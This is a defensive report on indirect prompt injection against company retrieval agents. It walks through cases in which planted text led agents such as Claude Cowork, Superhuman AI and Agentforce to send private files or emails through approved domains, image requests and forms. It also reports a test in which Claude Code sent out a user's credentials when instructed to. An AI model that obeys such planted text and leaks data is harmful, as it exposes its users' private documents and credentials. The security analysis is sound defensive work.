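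In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to use against AI agents.

Building tools takes effort, so some criminals presumably expect to make money from the attack. This makes future thefts more likely, but it isn't evidence that anyone has already stolen a company's documents this way. Criminals may also prefer payments to documents, because they would still have to sell stolen documents or use them for extortion.

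### Attempts against working agents

The clearest public attempt came from Alibaba Cloud. Overnight into 1 December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent to look up cloud resources through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began returning a long message addressed to the agent instead of the usual answer. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the message asked for the computer's login name and public network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The queries needed none of this information, and the developer sent none of it back.

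The connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so the message probably came from the company's servers and not from someone intercepting the traffic. On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such messages. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse system, which blocked the requests and asked for details to help separate suspicious automation from ordinary use. The company said it would use the information only for security. It also promised to trigger such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

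If frequency was the trigger, it is odd that the message also came back for a single request, as long as the request carried the official tool's identifier. The earlier hour of heavy use may have had a lasting effect on the developer's setup, and The Hacker News noted that another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, wrote on 7 December that the company had not confirmed that the change was in place.

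Alibaba Cloud was neither the agent's user nor its operator, so its message counts as indirect prompt injection whatever the motive. But the company asked for information about the user and the agent, not for a document collection. It has not said whether it received any data, and there is no public evidence that any agent complied, though some might well have. Cornelißen mentions ARTEX, a security-testing framework whose model carried out a planted command even though the framework had marked tool output as untrusted.

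Alibaba Cloud may not be the only company doing this. Security researcher James Kettle published the same text from another source about 40 minutes before the developer's requests began to fail. A target in a private bug-bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, had fed it to Kettle's AI testing tool. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two cases.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which anyone could email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and attacks on that model had succeeded far more often in some of Anthropic's own tests. If the emails were 6,000 independent attempts, the true chance of success per email would probably be below about 0.05%.

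The conditions favoured Fiu, however. Fiu had been instructed never to reveal that particular file in response to an email. A company can't protect 40,000 documents with the same rule, because its assistant has to use them to answer questions. Fiu was also told not to reply to emails, although it was able to. After about 500 messages, it noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. When a batch began with obvious attacks, it treated the rest with more suspicion, so Irarrázaval had to start processing each email in a fresh context. A real thief could send one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones.

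### What a theft would leave in the logs

A company that suspects a theft needs several kinds of record, because each covers only part of the path.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | The planted text, the searches and the tool calls | What the browser or file store did afterwards |
| Corpus access log | Which documents the agent opened | Why it opened them |
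| Proxy and DNS logs | Which outside sites the company's own machines contacted | Requests from a vendor's servers |
| Mail, file and ticket records | What the agent wrote and, often, who opened it | The text that prompted it |

For people who let coding agents use cloud command-line tools, Cornelißen advises searching agent transcripts, proxy logs and shell history (the record of commands run on a computer) for distinctive terms from the Alibaba Cloud message. If they find one, they should check whether the agent then read configuration files and sent something back. This works because the developer published the message. If an attack is unknown, there are no terms to search for.

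A company can't rely on the usual warning signs either. As Freestone points out, the attack involves no malicious program and no unusual login. Suppose that while working on the pump question, the company assistant also searches for salary tables and fetches a web page. The logs show searches and a fetch, as they would for hundreds of legitimate tasks. Someone would have to compare the salary search with the account manager's question to see that the search doesn't belong. Even that comparison would fail if the planted text asked only for the customer records that the question had already brought up.

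### What "no known exploitation" is worth

Vendors often announce a fix together with a statement that they know of no exploitation, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The statements may be entirely honest, but their value depends on how likely the vendor was to notice a theft. If q is the chance that a theft has happened, judged beforehand, and d is the chance that a theft would have come to light, then hearing of none changes the chance of a theft to

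q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 10%, for example, and a theft would have been discovered nine times out of ten, the lack of any report lowers the chance that one happened to about 1%. If a theft would have been discovered only one time in ten, the chance is still 9%. A vendor's statement would be much more useful if it listed which logs the vendor searched and what period they cover.

The chance that a theft of this kind becomes public is probably low. The logs have to capture it, someone has to recognise it, and the company has to disclose both the theft and its cause. A company might announce a data breach without ever learning that it began with instructions planted in a ticket.

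The absence of public cases is better evidence against many thefts than against a few. If 50 companies had lost documents this way and each case had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none had surfaced would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A handful of thefts could easily have stayed hidden. So could many more if the companies all missed them for the same reason, such as relying on a vendor's server whose logs nobody examines.

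The lack of reported thefts isn't evidence of hidden ones either, since attackers may have had little need for this method while stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws still worked. But the cases that become public are likely to be the conspicuous ones. The developer discovered Alibaba Cloud's message because requests stopped working, whereas a competent thief would try not to disrupt anything.

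## What should the agent be allowed to read and do?

No model reliably ignores planted instructions, so a company also has to limit what a model that follows them could give away. Permissions can do this, though they don't make the model harder to fool. In the formula for expected loss, p × m, they mainly reduce m, the number of documents that leave in a successful attack. Under least privilege, the company assistant could read only the documents and take only the actions that its current task needs. Ordinary software has to enforce both limits.

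### Checking access in the search

Suppose the company's standing instructions tell the assistant never to reveal salary tables outside the personnel team. The search still returns the tables and the model still reads them, so their secrecy depends on the model following that instruction and ignoring any planted one. If the search system instead leaves out every document the account manager can't open, the tables never reach the model. Adding this condition to the earlier formula for search gives

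R(q, D, u) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : u ∈ P(Dᵢ) }

where u is the person asking and P(Dᵢ) is the set of people who may read document Dᵢ.

Alpay and Alpay distinguish annotation, which describes a boundary to the model in words, from enforcement, which removes the forbidden material before the model runs. They prove that if a secret string is missing from the model's input, the chance of it appearing in the output is at most δ, the chance that the model produces it without having seen it. For a salary table, δ is practically zero. Annotation offers no such bound, because the model can still repeat what it has read. The proof covers only the exact string, and only if the search has removed every copy. The assistant can still find a salary that someone once quoted on an open wiki page.

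The search should apply permissions before it ranks results. If it picks the ten best matches from the whole corpus and then drops seven that the account manager can't open, the assistant gets only three, even if hundreds of permitted documents are relevant. Telling the model about the seven missing results would also reveal that the company has documents on the subject.

Permissions change as people move between teams, so the search system has to check them on every query. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, shows the danger with a hypothetical support agent that relies on permissions from start-up. An attacker takes over one of its components and can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

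### Whose rights the search should use

An agent can search under a shared service account, under its user's access rights, or with an access token that covers a single task. An access token is a digital pass that lets a program use a service, and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. Suppose the account manager can open 6,000 of the company's 40,000 documents, and the pump question needs at most 300: tickets about that pump, the product's wiki pages and the customer's emails.

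| Arrangement | Documents within reach | Whom the log can name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 40,000 | The agent | Planted text can reach documents the user can't open |
| User-delegated access | 6,000 | The user, and ideally the agent | Planted text can reach everything the user can open |
| Token for one task | 300 | The user, the agent and the task | Someone has to set the limits before the work starts |

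A company can make a shared account safer by filtering its results for each user, but the search system must then be able to identify the user making each request. *Why MCP security is different* points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't inherently give a connector's server this information.

Delegated access is much better than a shared account, but the agent can still reach everything its user can read. EchoLeak worked entirely within that limit. An agent working for a finance director, or for an administrator who can open every mailbox, may have nearly as much access as one using a shared account.

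A token for one task narrows this further. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a design in which each request creates a task token that records the request's purpose and limits. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action, and keeps them out of the model's context. The company should set the limits from the account manager's request before the agent reads any outside text. If the model chose them after reading a planted ticket, the attacker could influence the limits.

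Task limits are hard to set for open-ended questions because nobody knows in advance which documents will explain a fault. The cause might be in an engineer's email outside the 300. If the limits are too tight, the agent has to ask for more access, and staff who get such requests all day may start approving them without checking them.

### What the MCP specification settles

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision of the protocol's access rules, builds on OAuth, a common standard that lets one program act for a user at another service. A server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass them on, so a token for the ticket connector can't open the mailbox. Clients, the programs that connect an agent to these servers, should request only the scopes (named permissions) they need.

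These rules leave several gaps for a retrieval agent. Authorization is optional, and connectors that run on the user's own machine should get their credentials from their environment instead. The specification's sample scopes, "files:read" and "files:write", name a type of action but not documents, so the server would have to add the limit to 300 documents itself.

Scopes can also pile up. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, the client should ask for a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the missing ones:

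S_new = S_old ∪ S_needed

This spares users from losing permissions that other operations still need. But an agent that reads tickets, then searches email, then saves files may end the day with all three permissions, even though its last task needed only one. Starting each task with a new token prevents this buildup. The company also has to cancel the old token because, as OpenAI warns, stopping a task may leave tokens it has already issued to other services valid.

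Because the ticket connector may not pass on the token it receives, it needs another credential to query the ticket database. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) noted in May that the specification left this step to developers, who were improvising. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements in the July revision, which mostly help clients identify the right authority and support long-running work. None of them fills this gap. A developer may well give the connector a shared account for the database. The account manager's token would then limit access to the connector, but the connector itself could read every ticket.

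### Limiting what the tools can do

Tools that only read should have credentials that cannot write. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. Those controls are essential because a reading agent that can send any text to the acting agent can pass on a planted instruction. If it can send only a ticket number and one of four status codes, the code carries at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), so almost no private information can get through.

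If a tool must send something, the company can fix its recipients and webhook addresses in the configuration, after checking who can read what arrives there. An agent that has read private documents should have no write access to any ticket, folder or repository that outsiders can read.

A check at the tool can be effective even if the model is easily fooled. Alpay and Alpay show that if a model proposes forbidden actions at rate p and the check misses a share r of them, the rate of forbidden actions that go ahead is at most

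r × p

With a check that missed one proposal in 100, even the small models that proposed the forbidden action in 15 of 16 attempts would carry it out in only about 0.9% of attempts. A tool that cannot accept a new recipient would lower that rate further.

Such checks can't determine whether a permitted action belongs to the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. Similarly, the company assistant could email a summary of an unrelated contract to a team whose members are all on the approved list.

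Caps on searches and data volume limit the damage when other controls fail. In the earlier example, an agent lost about 800 documents over 1,000 readings by sending 200 at a time. If the harness let no more than ten documents leave per task, the loss would fall to about 40. The Microsoft agent needed four or five calls per question on average, so a call limit somewhat above that would rarely interrupt ordinary work, although long investigations would need an exception.

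The harness should apply the cap to the total for each task and each day. Some agents can start sub-agents, and if each sub-agent has its own cap, the total has no limit. If the cap applies only to each task, an attacker can file 50 tickets to get 50 times the cap. A cap also doesn't protect a secret short enough to fit within it, such as the security code in the SearchLeak demonstration.

### The Agents Rule of Two

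Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. It applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, and permits an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs". The company assistant does so whenever it reads a customer's ticket.
- B: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data". The wiki and the mailbox both count.
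- C: "An agent can change state or communicate externally". Sending an email does this, and so does editing a record.

If each letter equals 1 when the agent has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

A + B + C ≤ 2

An agent that needs all three and can't start a new session with an empty context must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

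Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders (BC), work in a test environment without real data (AC), or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft (AB). An agent can also switch configurations during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

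mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security weblog, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary and a plain admission that prompt injection remains unsolved. Some of the criticism concerns Meta's diagram, which, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". That goes too far, because an agent with A and C could still send spam or fill a public website with false information. Meta's text makes a narrower claim, that the rule avoids the most severe consequences. Property B also includes sensitive systems, so an agent that could delete production data would count as having all three properties.

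Evoke Security (2025) objects that the AB configuration may rely on human approval, which shifts the burden to users, and that other configurations make the agent less useful. Meta already concedes much of this in its post, which gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Meta also expects that some popular uses, such as unsupervised background work, won't fit the rule.

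In practice, developers can also miscount an agent's properties. A post on DEV Community argues that violations usually come from oversights, such as an answer that loads an image from an outside site. The developers of such an agent could mistakenly believe that it lacks C. Long-term memory can cause a similar error with A, because planted text may come back in a saved note.

Like the trifecta, the rule does not account for differences of degree, so an agent that can read one customer's file and an agent that can read the whole corpus both have property B. A company therefore needs the rule to choose a design and least privilege to decide how much each session can read.

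### Official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agents in December 2025. The list has separate entries for misused tools and for abuse of identity and privileges (OWASP, 2025). It cites EchoLeak as an example of an attacker hijacking an agent's goal and puts the GitHub case under supply-chain flaws, which is a little misleading because the connector had no bug. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond least privilege, because two agents with identical permissions can differ in how much they can do without a person's approval.

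OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, updated in August 2026, moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists narrow tool permissions and human sign-off on high-impact actions as remedies for it, and strict limits on what the model can retrieve as a remedy for data disclosure. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the move suggests that losses are now concentrated in autonomous systems. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the move to practitioners' belief that the threat is growing, which is weaker evidence than recorded losses.

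The six national agencies go further than OWASP, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. A company that followed this literally would not connect its mailbox or customer tickets, and could not use most of the assistants in this field. The agencies base their advice on expert judgement and invented scenarios, not measurements, so it's hard to tell how much risk the stricter advice avoids. Their recommendation to widen access in stages is easier to follow. The company could begin with product pages from the wiki, watch how the assistant behaves, and add the tickets later.

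### The company assistant, before and after

The company can cut the 15 source-to-exit pairs counted earlier by dividing the work into three sessions.

The main session uses a token for that task to answer the account manager's question. A bulletin session fetches the pump maker's web pages and has no private data. The account manager starts it by choosing the pump from a list, so the main session can't put anything into the request. A reply session writes to the customer.

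For the reply session, the company can use a principle that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. The session can then read only that customer's tickets and the wiki pages that customers may see. Even if the customer planted instructions in the ticket, the reply can't reveal anything they couldn't already read. This principle would be too strict for the main session, which has to compare a customer's complaint with internal records.

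| Exit | Pairs before | New rule | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Wiki, tickets, mailbox | Only the bulletin session can use it | None |
| Saved file | Wiki, tickets, mailbox | Only into a team folder that outsiders can't open | None, while the folder stays closed and the file store contacts no outside sites |
| Email | Wiki, tickets, mailbox | Only to the team's fixed addresses | None, if every recipient is on the staff |
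| Webhook | Wiki, tickets, mailbox | Fixed staff channel, with only the ticket number and status | None |
| Ticket reply | Wiki, tickets, mailbox | Only the reply session can use it | Wiki and tickets, limited to what the customer may read |

Two of the 15 pairs remain, and neither gives a genuine customer anything new. The company still has to check that the customer is genuine, because otherwise someone could file a ticket in another firm's name and receive that firm's records.

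The main session arguably fits Meta's AB configuration. Saving a file changes state if you read property C literally, but Meta's example lets an AB assistant send mail to trusted recipients. The count also omits the displayed answer, which isn't a tool but becomes an exit if the account manager's browser loads outside images. That adds three more pairs, one for each source. Closing this exit requires restrictions on outbound traffic, such as a domain allowlist, because limits on tools don't affect it.

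The new design is somewhat less convenient for the company. In the reply session, the agent can't tell the customer that other buyers have reported the same fault, which may be what the customer wants to know. The account manager has to read the internal summary and add that sentence personally.

### When approved connectors change

The table describes the company's tools on the day somebody checked them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* suggests that such a check can soon be out of date. PromptArmor found changes to capabilities, permissions or other features in 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%). Antipov's headline about the study in July 2026 claimed that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks, but PromptArmor's figure includes other kinds of changes too.

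The company tracked connectors in the two products' catalogues from mid-May to the end of June and counted what changed in those already live. It explains its method only briefly, and it sells connector monitoring. Its counts include:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
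| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 |
| Existing tools that went from read-only to writing | 12 |

Far fewer than 37% of connectors changed their permissions in the strict sense. Under 1% of the total, 21 connectors, went from read-only to being able to write. Slack's connector gained 33 scopes, Brex's 16 and Dropbox's eight. If the total of 86 added scopes includes all of these, at most 29 other connectors gained any, so no more than about 1.3% of connectors asked for wider scopes. The new instructions in 283 connectors also reflect a feature that ChatGPT had only just introduced, so some of the changes behind the 37% may not recur.

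In other respects, the study may understate how often connectors change. The two catalogues together listed 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 must have been added partway through and had less time to change. A connector can also become more dangerous without new scopes. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, and the number of those that can write rose from three to ten.

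Narrow tokens give some protection against such changes. Under the MCP specification, a client needs a new token to gain a scope, so a connector can't widen an existing token. But if the company originally granted permission to write anywhere in its file store, a new tool for sharing files may work immediately.

OpenAI recommends blocking newly added actions until the connector's owner in the company has reviewed them. Administrators can control individual tools in Claude, according to PromptArmor's *The risks of connectors in your AI applications*, but the level of control varies in other products. The company should also recount its source-to-exit pairs after each change. If its file connector gains a tool for sharing documents with outsiders, the main session has three new pairs until someone turns the tool off.

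## Can limits on outbound traffic stop the data leaving?

The redesigned company assistant can still leak data in a way that tool permissions don't cover, because the account manager's browser loads any image an answer contains. To prevent this, the company needs rules about where its software may send requests. Ordinary code can enforce these rules even after the model has followed planted instructions. Several well-known products had such rules and still leaked data, most often because an outsider could read what arrived at an approved address.

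### Domain allowlists

A domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site. With a domain allowlist, a program called a proxy checks every request the agent makes and refuses any whose domain isn't on the list. An attacker's own server isn't on the list, so the proxy blocks the simplest thefts, however persuasive the planted text is.

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. A proxy let it contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal files through that service alone. A user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a document that contained planted text. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate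 to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage without asking for approval. The attacker could open the file and ask Claude questions about it.

The proxy had worked as designed, since the data went to an approved domain. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws the lesson that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", which permits everything a site can do. If A is the list and F(a) is the set of functions available at domain a, the agent can use every function in

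⋃ F(a), for all a in A

A list with one entry can therefore permit a great deal. In this case, it permitted uploads to any Anthropic account in the world.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine that checks the account as well as the domain. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the access token issued to that Cowork session, so an attacker's credentials no longer work. It also blocks settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside page for the agent. The check has to run on the user's side because an upload from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer.

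Johann Rehberger found the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness but not fixed it, so Cowork had it too. Anthropic says the standard isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. The fix is another proxy of Anthropic's own, so it could also fail.

Approved sites can also redirect requests elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that checking only the first address may let through a request that ends at an attacker's server. A proxy needs to check every address along the way.

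### Bans on addresses the model builds

An allowlist poorly suits an agent that has to read the open web, because nobody can list every useful site in advance. Anthropic's web fetch tool instead restricts addresses by their source, accepting those from the user or a search but not those the model has written itself.

Ayush Paul's demonstration, described earlier, relied on the tool following links in fetched pages, which it no longer does. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

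Even before that repair, the ban greatly reduced how much an attacker could take. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, the tool accepted addresses of up to 250 characters. If Claude had been free to write them, ten fetches could have carried nearly 2,500 characters, about a page of text. With a choice of 32 links each time, as in the earlier example, ten fetches could carry only about ten letters, though a six-digit security code would still need just four fetches. Anthropic set no default cap on fetches, but in the guide it acknowledged a remaining risk and suggested that developers set a cap, restrict the domains or turn the tool off.

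The ban also depends on the software correctly identifying who supplied an address. Willison pointed out in 2025 that developers often paste outside text into what the system treats as the user's message, so an address in that text counts as one the user supplied.

OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says this protection also covers searches by ChatGPT's deep research feature.

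*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, calls the rule a significant improvement, although small leaks remain possible. Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's product teams may not apply it. An earlier version of the protection was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

The same idea works for links in an answer. Glean sells a search assistant for companies, and its *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes an option to check where each link came from and remove risky ones before the user sees them. The check distinguishes links the model invented from real links returned by a tool the customer hasn't marked as trusted. Customers have to choose their trusted tools carefully, because even their own ticket search returns text that strangers wrote.

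### Content security policies

Controlling the account manager's browser takes a content security policy, because neither a proxy around the agent nor a rule for its fetch tool applies to the browser. Nothing the model writes in its answer can change that policy.

The weak point in Superhuman's list of approved domains was a Google domain that also hosts forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which a user asked for a summary of recent mail, including an unopened message that contained planted text. The browser then tried to load an image from the approved Google domain, and that request submitted private emails to a form the researchers controlled.

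A single answer could send out the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. In another test, one answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Few public figures exist for how many documents one successful attack can take, but these show that an image request can carry far more than a subject line.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. It made further repairs later in December and in January, after PromptArmor reported more problems. One of the flaws was in the assistant's web search, which could open any address. Even a perfect image policy would not have blocked those requests, because they did not come from the page in the user's browser.

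In April 2026, about three months after publishing this case, PromptArmor reported a theft through the same kind of form in OpenAI's Codex agent. Its report, *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, says OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

In ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the policy became unsafe without anyone editing it because the registration of an approved domain had lapsed. When an employee asked the agent about a sales lead that contained planted text, the agent gathered data about other leads, and an image request carried it to that domain. The news site Salesforce Ben quotes Noma Security, which found the flaw, as saying the lapse created "a trusted exfiltration channel" for anyone who bought the domain. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

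Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs on 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report. Trusted URLs checks what the agent writes, so it can also catch an ordinary link that a user might click, which a policy on images would not block.

Trusted URLs is still an allowlist, so a careless entry can weaken it. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) reported that Salesforce told customers to add the outside addresses their agents needed, such as feedback forms on a Google service. A customer who approved the whole service instead of its own form could repeat Superhuman's mistake. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* warns against broad entries that cover sites where anyone can publish, and recommends blocking images even from approved sites unless the agent needs them. SalesBleed later used DNS lookups to bypass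 Trusted URLs, a flaw Salesforce has also fixed.

### Lockdown Mode

A vendor can turn off the features that connect to outside systems instead of sorting safe addresses from unsafe ones. OpenAI released an optional setting that does this, called Lockdown Mode, in June 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* stresses that the setting disables these features deterministically, meaning that the model plays no part in the decision. The table is based on OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*.

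| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT doesn't fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users can't give them network access |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can use files the user uploads but can't download others |
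| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Stored copies are useful because ChatGPT can read them without sending a request to the site's server. An attacker who runs a website can still plant text there, and that text may still distort ChatGPT's answer. Willison (2026) wrote of the setting, "This looks really good to me." The setting removes the part of the lethal trifecta that he considers easiest to remove.

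Lockdown Mode protects a company less than the table suggests. In employer-managed workspaces, it does not automatically turn off the apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services. Administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. These apps are a retrieval agent's main sources of private data, and data can often leave through them too. Users with personal or small-business accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

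OpenAI's advice to administrators is better than a list of approved apps. OpenAI advises against any action by an untrusted app. For a trusted app, it considers writing high-risk unless the administrator can confirm that a malicious outsider won't see the result. By this standard, letting GitHub's connector write to public repositories would be high-risk, even though GitHub is a trusted company.

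The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's web-page preview. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on 18 September. A restriction like this is complete only if it covers every feature that can cause a network request, including those that people don't think of as connected to the internet. Sandboxes have the same problem. Copilot's supposedly isolated code interpreter let data out in ReLeak, and Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* describes a similar leak from ChatGPT's code environment. OpenAI has fixed that leak too.

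### The domain is the wrong thing to check

In the Cowork, Superhuman and Agentforce cases, the software correctly confirmed that the domain was on the list of allowed domains, but that check doesn't show who can read the data sent there. The risk is greatest on large platforms, where the company and the attacker may be customers of the same service.

A company can reduce this risk by examining each entry before approving it:

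| What to find out about an approved site | Where it mattered | How to narrow the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders can have accounts there | Claude Cowork | Accept only requests with the company's own credentials |
| Whether outsiders can create forms or logs that collect data | Superhuman, Codex, Google Antigravity | Approve one exact address, or remove the site |
| Whether the site fetches other addresses on request | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Block that function, or remove the site |
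| Who owns the domain and when the registration ends | Agentforce | Check ownership regularly and delete unused entries |

Some of these answers will change, because a file-hosting service may add public forms, or a marketing team may let a domain lapse without knowing that a security policy still mentions it. Someone in the company therefore has to be responsible for the list and review it. If a large platform has too many functions for anyone to identify them all, leaving it off the list is safer than trying to approve part of it.

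Better entries in the list of permitted addresses would not have prevented every failure. Paul's demonstration worked because a choice between permitted addresses can itself carry information, and Check Point's worked because the restriction did not apply to one feature. A list of outside domains also does not cover a deferred channel that begins with a write to the company's own systems. Salesforce dealt with such writes separately. According to its *Security Advisories*, in August 2025 it began requiring a person to confirm several standard actions before its agents performed them, including adding a comment to a support case.

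### What the limits achieve

The many public failures are a biased sample, so we can't conclude from them that these controls don't work. Researchers publish the requests that get through, and nobody reports the ones that a proxy blocks every day.

The main argument for limiting outbound traffic is that the limits don't depend on the model's judgement. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that included stealing the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them. Although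 this was not indirect prompt injection, blocking a request works the same way regardless of who wrote the instructions.

The Cowork case supports the same argument. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, Opus 4.5, a stronger model known to resist planted text better, also sent files to an attacker's account. Anthropic's check on the session token stops both thefts, and would do so even if the model always obeyed planted instructions.

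Vendors can also repair these controls quickly. Superhuman turned off the features that leaked in one weekend. A company that buys its model from someone else could not have retrained it in that time, and could not have been sure that retraining would work. Like Microsoft's fixes to Copilot, each repair also closed a known route to any planted text that would have used it, though the Codex case shows that closing a route in one product does not protect other products.

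### What the limits cost

The burden of these limits depends on how much the agent relies on outside sites. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used before enforcement began, or risk disruption. A company with dozens of agents may have trouble finding all those domains, and a hurried administrator may approve more than necessary. OpenAI also objects that strict lists of sites can produce frequent warnings, which people may learn to click through without thinking.

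The rules would also make the pump question slower to answer. Under Anthropic's repaired rule, the assistant could open the pump maker's list of service bulletins but not follow a link from it to the right bulletin. A search would have to return the bulletin's address, or the account manager would have to paste it in. If the assistant could read only stored copies, it might miss a safety notice the maker published that morning. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode.

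Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's own security staff. Businesses asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the reason was that the isolation also blocked the monitoring software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

In some products, though, a tighter limit makes the agent more convenient. Claude Code originally asked for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic then put it in a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets it write only in the user's project folder. Permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do most of its work without access to anything dangerous.

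The company can get much of this benefit by applying the strictest rules to the main session, which reads the tickets, the wiki and the mailbox and doesn't need the open web. It can block all of that session's outbound traffic, including DNS lookups for outside sites, except to the team's email and chat services and the service that runs the model. It should allow requests to those services only with the company's own credentials, as Anthropic now does for Cowork, and display answers without outside images. The bulletin session needs a longer list of allowed sites, but it holds no private documents, so a bad entry on that list would expose little more than which pump someone had looked up.

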